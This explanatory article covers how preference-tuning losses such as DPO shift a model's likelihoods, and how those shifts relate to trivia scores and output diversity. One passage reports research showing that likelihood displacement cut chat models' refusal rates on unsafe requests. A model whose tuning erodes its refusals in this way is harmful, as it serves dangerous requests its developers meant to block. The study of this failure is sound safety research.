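# Factual recall and output diversity in language models after preference tuning

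## What preference tuning, factual recall and output diversity are

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tuned two models from Cohere this way. The versions that kept a higher likelihood on the better answers scored higher on trivia-style questions, while versions with a somewhat lower likelihood wrote more varied text.

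### From next-token prediction to preference tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For three tokens:

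P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model assigns a higher probability to real text. The model learns most of its facts at this stage, from trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

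Supervised fine-tuning, the first part of that conversion, keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example prompts with good answers, so it learns to reply. Preference tuning usually comes next. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. People can judge the answers, though in most of the popular public datasets another AI model does. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning gives the model one answer to imitate token by token, whereas preference tuning works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid.

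The training stages differ greatly in size. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 2.3 million worked examples for supervised fine-tuning and about 200,000 preference pairs. The last stage, reinforcement learning, uses about 105,000 prompts and rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the checker as "a deterministic rule-based verifier" that replaces learned preferences.

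Not every developer follows this order. DeepSeek R1's recipe mixes preferences into a final round of reinforcement learning, and Lambert describes 2026 recipes that train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Experiments that apply only preference tuning, such as Shi and colleagues' on models that could already follow instructions, therefore study one part of a commercial model's training.

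Developers use the pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, usually a modified copy of the language model that outputs a single score, to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their starting values.

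A direct alignment algorithm adjusts the language model's probabilities directly on the stored pairs, without a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) targets a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. Shi and colleagues tested both, along with a third method whose hinge loss stops widening the gap once it reaches a set margin.

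In its standard form, a direct alignment algorithm trains a model on text that people or models wrote in advance, while reinforcement learning trains the model on its own current output. Direct alignment can also use current output. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the current model writes two answers, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pair.

### The log-likelihood of an answer

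"Likelihood" in the opening finding means completion log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole answer, given the prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle when an answer has hundreds of tokens and a very small probability.

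The answer "Bob Dylan" to the question of who wrote "Knockin' on Heaven's Door" might consist of three tokens: "Bob", "Dylan" and a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02, or a mean of −0.34 per token.

A wordier reply, "The singer Bob Dylan wrote that song", has eight tokens, counting the end marker. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "The" and 0.9 to each token after it.

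| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Sum of logs | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Dylan | 3 | 0.36 | −1.02 | −0.34 |
| The singer Bob Dylan wrote that song | 8 | 0.19 | −1.65 | −0.21 |

The short answer has the higher summed log-probability, but the long one has the higher mean. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by at most one, so the sum can't rise as the answer grows. The mean removes that penalty and measures how predictable the tokens are on average. It can favour long answers whose words are easy to predict after the first few.

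Shi and colleagues trained their DPO and IPO runs on the sum, and their hinge runs on the mean because it performed better. They report the mean for all three, so the DPO and IPO results show a slightly different quantity from the one used in training.

Shi and colleagues computed likelihood on pairs of answers held out from training. They used 647 such pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model rated the answers of other models. By their definition, a "high-likelihood" model gives high probability to these stored answers. This likelihood doesn't measure how probable the model makes the right answer to a trivia question, so the experiments have to establish any link between the two.

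### Factual recall and the word "memorisation"

One way to test a model's factual recall is to ask it questions without giving it any sources to consult. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this closed-book question answering, after exams for which students have to learn the material beforehand. Unless the model guesses correctly by luck, a correct answer means the fact must be stored in its parameters.

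Shi and colleagues used two standard sets of questions. Natural Questions Open consists of queries that people typed into a web search engine and that can be answered from English Wikipedia. One is "who does the voice of mickey mouse on mickey mouse clubhouse?", for which the accepted answers are Bret Iwan and Wayne Allwine. TriviaQA's questions come from quiz-league websites. One is about who became British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour, and its accepted answers include six ways of writing Henry Campbell-Bannerman's name. Both datasets came with documents that contain the answers, but in closed-book tests the model doesn't see them. Testers compare the model's reply with the accepted answers, either by requiring an exact match or by counting shared words.

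Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. The official test questions for both datasets are private, so researchers usually report results on the development set, and papers name the splits inconsistently. Shi and colleagues used 3,610 validation questions from Natural Questions Open and 7,993 from TriviaQA. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) also lists 3,610 questions for Natural Questions, labelled as a test set, but 11,313 for TriviaQA, so two TriviaQA scores may well be based on different questions.

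Factual recall means producing a correct fact that the model learned in pretraining, in any wording. Much of the literature calls this memorisation. Roberts and colleagues write that a closed-book model must have "memorized" its knowledge, and Shi and colleagues describe their higher question-answering scores as better memorisation of factual patterns. *NanoKnow* (2026) goes further and takes the better closed-book scores of larger models to show that these models "memorize more of their training data".

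In work on privacy and copyright, the same word usually means verbatim memorisation, where the model reproduces a stretch of its training text exactly or nearly so. A model that replies "Campbell-Bannerman took over from Balfour" has recalled a fact, even though that sentence may appear nowhere in its training data. A model might also recite the first page of a novel and still get a question about the plot wrong. Both abilities plausibly grow with model size, which may be why the usage in *NanoKnow* seems natural, but a closed-book score measures only factual recall. Shi and colleagues didn't test for copying, so their finding concerns facts and doesn't show whether a high-likelihood model copies more.

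### Two kinds of diversity

Whether variety is good depends on the request. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that a question like "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, so a model whose answers vary in content must sometimes be wrong. Varied wording does no harm. For a short story or a brainstorm, a model fails if its answers are all alike. Many requests call for both accuracy and variety. For example, someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs settled facts about drug interactions and a range of treatments to consider.

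Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) distinguished two kinds of output diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Per-input diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, measured the diversity within each set of 16 and averaged the results. Cross-input diversity is how much a model's answers to different prompts differ. To measure it, they pooled the first answer to each prompt and measured the diversity of the pool.

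A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt can have high cross-input diversity, but it has no per-input diversity. For example, it might repeat one story word for word whenever it is asked for a story about a lighthouse, and repeat another whenever it is asked for one about a baker. One of the measures that Kirk and colleagues use is 1 minus the average similarity between answers. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, so this model's per-input score is 0.

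A user would not notice low output diversity from a single response, but would quickly notice it after asking for ten ideas in ten separate attempts. So would a company whose thousands of customers send similar requests.

The more varied text in the opening finding has higher cross-input diversity. Shi and colleagues kept both of Kirk and colleagues' terms, but they replaced repeated sampling for per-input diversity with an estimate from the model's next-token probabilities, which takes less compute.

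### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

A model's output depends on both its probabilities and the method used to choose a token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer and per-input diversity is zero for any model. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature adjusts these probabilities before the draw. The decoder raises each one to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. Lower temperatures bring sampling closer to greedy decoding, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

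These settings vary between studies and can determine how much variety there is to measure. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. For open-ended prompts, Shi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.75, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 75 per cent of the probability. In the example just given, the temperature raises the top token's probability to 78 per cent. If the decoder applies temperature before top-p, as is usual, it picks that token every time, even though the model gave the alternatives a combined 40 per cent.

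Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding for the factual questions, as Roberts and colleagues had. A greedy score depends only on which token is most probable at each step. Tuning could make "Dylan" much less probable and the model would still answer "Bob Dylan", as long as no other token became more probable. Sampled text, by contrast, can change whenever probability shifts among the tokens the decoder allows.

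## How preference tuning changes the likelihood of preferred answers

Direct alignment algorithms widen the gap in likelihood between the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair. DPO and IPO don't require the preferred answer itself to become more likely, and in practice it often becomes less likely. How far its likelihood moves depends on the loss, the settings and the training pairs. Shi and colleagues varied the loss and its settings to produce models from the same starting model with higher and lower likelihoods for the preferred answers.

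### The DPO, IPO and hinge losses

A loss is the number that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. Call the prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. The model in training gives an answer the probability π(y|x). The reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before preference tuning, gives it π₀(y|x). Two log-ratios measure how far each answer's log-likelihood has moved since the start:

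r⁺ = log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x)

r⁻ = log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)

A positive log-ratio means the answer has become more likely. DPO and IPO both use the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred answers, Δ = r⁺ − r⁻.

**DPO loss = −log σ(βΔ)**

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β. With a smaller β, the model needs a larger Δ to reach the same loss, so it usually moves further from the reference model. The loss approaches zero as Δ grows but never reaches it, so training always puts some pressure on the model to increase Δ. This pressure is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ), so it weakens as Δ grows.

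**IPO loss = (τΔ − ½)²**

This loss is zero when Δ equals 1/(2τ), where τ is a constant that the developer chooses. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. If Δ exceeds the target, the loss rises again and training reduces Δ. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, were concerned that DPO is too weakly constrained and may put all the probability on one answer.

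**Hinge loss = max(0, γ − [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)]) + α log(1 + e^(1 − r⁺))**

The first part doesn't involve the reference model, and it is zero once the preferred answer's log-likelihood exceeds the rejected one's by γ, which Shi and colleagues set to 1. The second part, with weight α, falls as r⁺ rises, so it directly favours a more likely preferred answer. *SLiC-HF* (2023), from which Shi and colleagues took the hinge loss, replaces the second part with a cross-entropy term that trains the model to imitate a target text.

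### How the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-likelihood of −40 and the rejected answer −42. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are initially 0 and the DPO loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, the three changes below each reduce the loss by the same amount.

| | Preferred | Rejected | r⁺ | r⁻ | Δ | DPO loss |
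|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer rises | −30 | −52 | 10 | −10 | 20 | 0.127 |
| Preferred answer stays put | −40 | −62 | 0 | −20 | 20 | 0.127 |
| Both answers fall | −50 | −72 | −10 | −30 | 20 | 0.127 |

In the last row, the preferred answer has become about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely, and the rejected answer about ten trillion times less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log probability.

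IPO limits the difference but also allows the preferred answer to become less likely. With τ = 0.1, log-likelihoods of −45 and −52 give Δ = 5 and a loss of zero, although the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than at the start. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both methods control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from its starting value.

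The hinge loss gives more protection, depending on α. Shi and colleagues computed it from per-token means. With 20 tokens in each answer, the change in the last row lowers the preferred answer's mean from −2.0 to −2.5 and the rejected answer's from −2.1 to −3.6. The first part of the loss drops from 0.9 to 0, while the second part, before weighting by α, rises from 1.31 to 1.70. The total still falls unless α is above about 2.3.

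The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so one answer's probability can fall only if others rise. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three answers. A model that assigns a probability of 0.2 to the preferred answer, 0 to the rejected answer and 0.8 to a third answer has a DPO loss of zero. The supervised fine-tuning loss would be zero only if the preferred answer had a probability of 1. The training pair contains no information about whether the third answer is good.

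### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the name likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the probability shifts to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, training on many examples or long answers, or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues showed that it also occurs with a single prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After brief supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives some of their results at the point in training where the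 preferred token had lost the most probability, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
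| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the preferred token lost almost all its probability, but the notable gains went to tokens such as lowercase "yes", which barely changes the meaning. A large fall in the likelihood of a stored answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the content of the model's answer has changed. In the "No" over "Never" runs, however, the opposite answer, "Yes", also gained probability. Results were similar with IPO and with base models that had no supervised fine-tuning.

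A language model represents the text so far as a vector, or list of numbers, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by taking the dot product of the text's vector and the token's vector, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two token vectors are similar, most of what they have in common cancels out.

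For example, suppose "No" has the vector (3, 1), "Never" has (3, 2) and "Yes" has (−2, −3). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1). A step equal to this difference lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap between them widens as intended. But it also raises the score of "Yes" by 3. Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the score of "No" again. Razin and colleagues account for both changes and find that the preferred token's likelihood tends to fall more when its vector is more similar to that of the dispreferred token.

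For longer answers, the similarity between the text vectors matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the text vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score means more similar answers. To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, a dataset Shi and colleagues also used, and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred answers' likelihood fell further in groups with higher scores, but rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, didn't predict the effect. With the same model and loss, the choice of pairs can therefore determine whether preferred answers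 gain or lose likelihood.

Displacement can make models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse such requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the two answers in those pairs were very similar. On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead.

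These cases are unusually clear because the answers are easy to sort into "yes" and "no" or into refusals and compliance. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there may often be benign. They also found it difficult to describe in general which long answers gain probability. For factual questions, the outcome would depend on whether probability shifts to rewordings of the right answer or to wrong answers.

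### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that when training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, the probability moves mainly to whatever output was already most likely. They called this the squeezing effect.

Take a model that gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and suppose training pushes down the last one. The gradient step lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the top token's score rises most. A step of size 1 gives these results:

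| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | 0.803 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.139 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability could fall by at most 0.01, yet the top token's rose by about 0.10. Most of that increase came from the two tokens in between, which training neither favoured nor rejected. If the preferred token were one of those two, pushing the rejected token down would also push the preferred one down. Ren and Sutherland found that the other tokens lose more probability when the rejected one was already unlikely. Rejected tokens are often unlikely in stored preference pairs, since other models or people usually wrote the answers.

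They tested the idea on small models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters), using 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. During DPO, the log-likelihood fell for preferred answers, rejected answers and rewordings of both. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-likelihood of the most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data. Shi and colleagues trained for one epoch at most, so squeezing in their models may have been weaker.

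Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to add the rejected answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, so that these answers were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude 3.

Pairs sampled from the model itself should also reduce squeezing, since the model already assigns its own answers fairly high probability. But displacement can still occur, as it did in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, which used such pairs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already distinguish from good ones but that still produce large, noisy gradients.

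Squeezing concentrates probability on a few tokens, which should make repeated samples more alike, whereas spreading probability over many alternatives would make them more varied. The preferred answer's likelihood can fall in either case, so it isn't enough on its own to predict whether per-input diversity will rise.

### The added negative log-likelihood term

A common way to keep preferred answers likely is to add a second term to the loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the preferred answer. This is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, divide it by the number of tokens in the answer, n:

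Total loss = DPO loss − (α/n) log π(y⁺|x)

In the earlier example with 20-token answers and α = 1, the total loss starts at 0.693 + 2.0 = 2.693. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls to −50 and that of the rejected answer falls to −72, the loss becomes 0.127 + 2.5 = 2.627, slightly below its starting value. If the preferred answer rises to −30 and the rejected one falls to −52, the loss becomes 0.127 + 1.5 = 1.627. The added term therefore makes the loss much lower when the preferred answer rises than when both fall, but at this weight it doesn't rule out a fall in both.

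Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on school mathematics problems using DPO with the extra term. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that didn't. One round of training raised accuracy on the test problems from 55.6 per cent to 73.1 per cent with the term, and to 61.8 per cent with DPO alone. The log-likelihood of the preferred solutions rose with the term and fell without it. Three more rounds with the term, each using new solutions from the latest model, brought accuracy to 81.6 per cent.

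Imitating the correct solutions without any rejected ones gave only 65.2 per cent. It also made the incorrect solutions more likely, because they resembled the correct ones. Both parts of the loss seem to matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DPO can teach a model to tell good reasoning from bad without teaching it to write good reasoning, which the NLL term trains directly.

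Large developers adopted the term for more general training. Meta used it with a weight of 0.2 for the Llama 3 models, including Llama 3.1. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added it to preserve the desired formatting and keep the log-probability of preferred answers from falling. Meta also left special formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss would try to raise and lower their probability at the same time.

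NVIDIA added a weighted NLL term to DPO when training Nemotron-4 340B. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that because this term trains the model to imitate preferred answers, NVIDIA used a reward model to select good ones where no known correct answer was available. NVIDIA also criticises DPO for ignoring how much better the preferred answer is, which can make a model "unlearn" rejected answers that were nearly as good. Its alternative aims for a gap between the two answers that matches their difference in reward, and includes the NLL term with a weight of only 0.00001. Such weights aren't directly comparable across papers, because some average the term over an answer's tokens and others sum it.

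*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the method worked better than plain DPO for training models to take several people's perspectives into account. It isn't always the best fix for displacement. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term stopped the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. Shi and colleagues found that the term had little effect on diversity or win rate unless it changed the preferred answers' likelihood.

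### Over-optimisation in direct alignment algorithms

In over-optimisation, a model keeps moving away from its starting point but stops improving or gets worse. Researchers first studied it in RLHF, where a model can exploit errors in the reward model. The original DPO paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), raised the question of whether a slight drop in performance late in training was the same problem.

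In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones from the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates generally rose and then fell. With a small β, most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. IPO and larger models were less prone to this decline.

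Rafailov and colleagues found the same curve when they plotted win rates against the fall in the preferred answers' likelihood. Summaries were better with some fall in likelihood but worse with a larger one. They consider an initial fall normal, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first. That makes those answers especially likely at the start, so almost any later change will reduce their likelihood.

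They attribute the eventual decline to the pairs covering only a tiny share of all possible answers, which leaves the loss under-constrained. For example, if there are three possible answers and two raters disagree about which of the first two is better, DPO's loss is lowest whenever those two are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 meet this condition, but so do 0, 0 and 1, where the model always gives an answer that nobody has rated.

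Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, proposed a remedy for this drift. They showed that the DPO and IPO losses contain an implicit penalty for moving away from the reference model, but with stored pairs it works properly only while the model is still close to its starting point. Sampling new answers throughout training would fix this at a high computing cost. Their cheaper method multiplies each stored pair's loss by a weight:

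w = [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] × [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] = e^(r⁺ + r⁻)

Pairs that the current model would still be likely to write get more weight, and a cap stops any one pair from dominating. In the worked example where both answers become less likely, r⁺ + r⁻ is −40 and the weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. At that weight the pair has practically no further influence, so training on it stops long before the preferred answer becomes 22,000 times less likely.

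Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B. In summarisation with a small β, most of the other methods peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined, while their method kept improving or levelled off. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge, their method won 74.0 per cent of comparisons with the preferred answers, against 71.1 per cent for DPO and 66.5 per cent for DPO with an added NLL term. Adding the NLL term lowered the win rate here, although it had helped Pang and colleagues considerably. The preferred solutions in Pang and colleagues' work had all reached a correct result, whereas a preferred reply in a dialogue is only the better of two and may not be worth imitating closely.

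## Higher likelihood and better question-answering scores

Shi and colleagues measured factual recall with a score that drops when a correct answer contains extra words, so some of the rise in scores at higher likelihood may come from shorter answers rather than better recall. They repeated part of the test with an AI judge that could accept longer answers and found a similar trend.

### The training runs and the main result

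Shi and colleagues released the work in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They started with Command R 7B and Command R 35B, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For training, they used 62,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. A second, private dataset had more than 100,000 examples, including conversations in several languages, synthetic code, and tasks such as using tools, writing database queries and keeping to a requested length.

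They tried six values of one setting for each of the three losses (β for DPO, τ for IPO and α for the hinge loss), giving 18 combinations. With batches of 32 pairs, a full epoch on UltraFeedback takes about 1,960 steps. Runs with the same model and data saw the same pairs, so differences in likelihood between them came from the loss, its setting, the learning rate and the length of training.

The researchers compared each model's mean log-likelihood on the held-out preferred answers with its closed-book scores on Natural Questions Open and TriviaQA. Models with higher likelihood had higher scores. The researchers call this trend clear and show it in plots of the UltraFeedback runs, but they give no correlation coefficient in the text, so it is hard to say how many points scores rose for a given rise in likelihood. They think improving recall can reduce the diversity they measured in open-ended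 writing.

### Exact match and word-level F1

Before computing exact match or word-level F1, researchers convert the model's answer and the reference answers to lower case and remove punctuation and articles ("a", "an" and "the"). Exact match depends only on whether the resulting strings are identical:

**Exact match = 1 if the answer equals any reference answer, otherwise 0**

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the model's answer has n words, the reference has m, and they share s. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, s/n. Word recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, s/m. It is a different thing from factual recall, despite the name. F1 combines the two:

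**F1 = 2 × precision × word recall / (precision + word recall) = 2s / (n + m)**

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the second form. If a question has several reference answers, the tester uses the one that yields the highest F1. The final score is the average over all questions, as Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*.

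Shi and colleagues reported F1, and an example from their appendix shows how strongly it depends on length. The question was where Dakar is on the world map, and the reference answer was "Senegal". A high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100 per cent. A model with a middling likelihood also gave the right country, replying that Dakar is the capital of Senegal, in West Africa, and adding a sentence about its position on the Atlantic coast. That answer has 22 words, not counting four uses of "the", and shares one with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (22 + 1) = 2/23, or 8.7 per cent. Its exact-match score would be 0.

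When a correct answer includes a one-word reference once, s and m are both 1, so F1 is 2/(n + 1). *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering (2023)* lists an average reference length of 2.16 words for Natural Questions, so the table also shows two-word references. The model's answer contains the full reference in every row.

| Words in the model's answer | F1, one-word reference | F1, two-word reference |
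|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 57% |
| 10 | 18% | 33% |
| 22 | 8.7% | 17% |

Most of the loss comes from the first few extra words. Even a short sentence such as "Dakar is in Senegal" scores only 40 per cent.

F1 can also be too generous. If the reference answer is "George W. Bush" and a model names his father, "George H. W. Bush", all three words of the reference appear in the model's four-word answer, so the wrong president gets an F1 of 86 per cent. *How Correct Is Your Answer? (2026)* criticises word-overlap scores because they can mark correct paraphrases as wrong and reward wrong answers that look similar to the reference.

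### How much of the trend could come from answer length

A change in style can greatly change a model's average F1 without changing its factual recall. Suppose models A and B each answer 40 per cent of a set of questions correctly and score zero on the rest. Each reference answer is one word. Model A gives 90 per cent of its correct answers in one word and the others in 22 words, while model B gives half in each form. Model A's average F1 is 36 per cent and model B's is 22 per cent.

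Kamalloo and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model. They gave 301 questions from Natural Questions Open to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They tested it with the question alone and with 64 sample questions and their short answers added to the prompt. Two people judged whether each reply was correct, and a third settled disagreements.

| Prompt | Exact match | F1 | Accuracy judged by people |
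|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
| With 64 sample questions and answers | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% |

The samples raised F1 by 23 points but accuracy by only 4.4 points. Without the samples, the model tended to write long statements with extra information. F1 and exact match also ranked the 12 systems in the study poorly. Their rank correlations with human judgement were 0.37 and 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order.

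*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* reports a similar result for models that received relevant documents with each question. People judged 961 of 1,200 answers correct, but only 22 per cent of those correct answers passed exact match, and the average F1 of the correct answers was 0.45. Among correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, the most common problem was that the model's answer was more elaborate than the reference.

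The same thing could happen in Shi and colleagues' experiments if tuning made some models wordier than others. This is plausible for models tuned on the UltraFeedback dataset. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dataset's answers average about 305 tokens and that GPT-4 rated them partly on helpfulness. A model whose behaviour changed more during tuning might start to answer trivia questions in full sentences too. The second appendix example, from TriviaQA, fits this. When the question was how many Rings of Power there were, a high-likelihood model output "20", while a mid-likelihood model output the same number in a sentence about who received them. That sentence also has 22 words without articles, so its F1 is again 8.7 per cent. But two selected examples don't show how often the other models were wrong, rather than just wordier, when high-likelihood models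 were right.

### The GPT-4o check

Shi and colleagues recognised that style could affect the scores, so they gave GPT-4o each question, its reference answer and the model's output, and asked whether the output was correct. GPT-4o could reply "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the model's score was the percentage of "Yes" replies. These scores were consistently higher than the F1 scores and showed a similar trend with likelihood.

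This is good evidence that answer length isn't the whole explanation. A judge that follows the instructions should accept both answers about Dakar, so a difference in wordiness alone shouldn't make the judged scores rise with likelihood. Some of the higher-likelihood models probably answered more questions correctly.

The check doesn't show how much of the rise in F1 comes from phrasing. Suppose F1 rose by 20 points between the lowest- and highest-likelihood models, while judged accuracy rose by 5. Both plots would slope upwards, but most of the rise in F1 would come from phrasing. Comparing the two trends would require their slopes, and Shi and colleagues say only that the trends have a similar direction.

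Judges also make mistakes, especially with long answers. Kamalloo and colleagues looked at 86 answers that InstructGPT had produced from the question alone and that people had rejected. InstructGPT itself, serving as an earlier kind of AI judge, accepted 30 of them because it missed invented details, while GPT-4 accepted 9. Such errors would raise the scores of wordier models. If those models had lower likelihood, lenient judging would have made the upward trend look weaker, so leniency is unlikely to have caused it.

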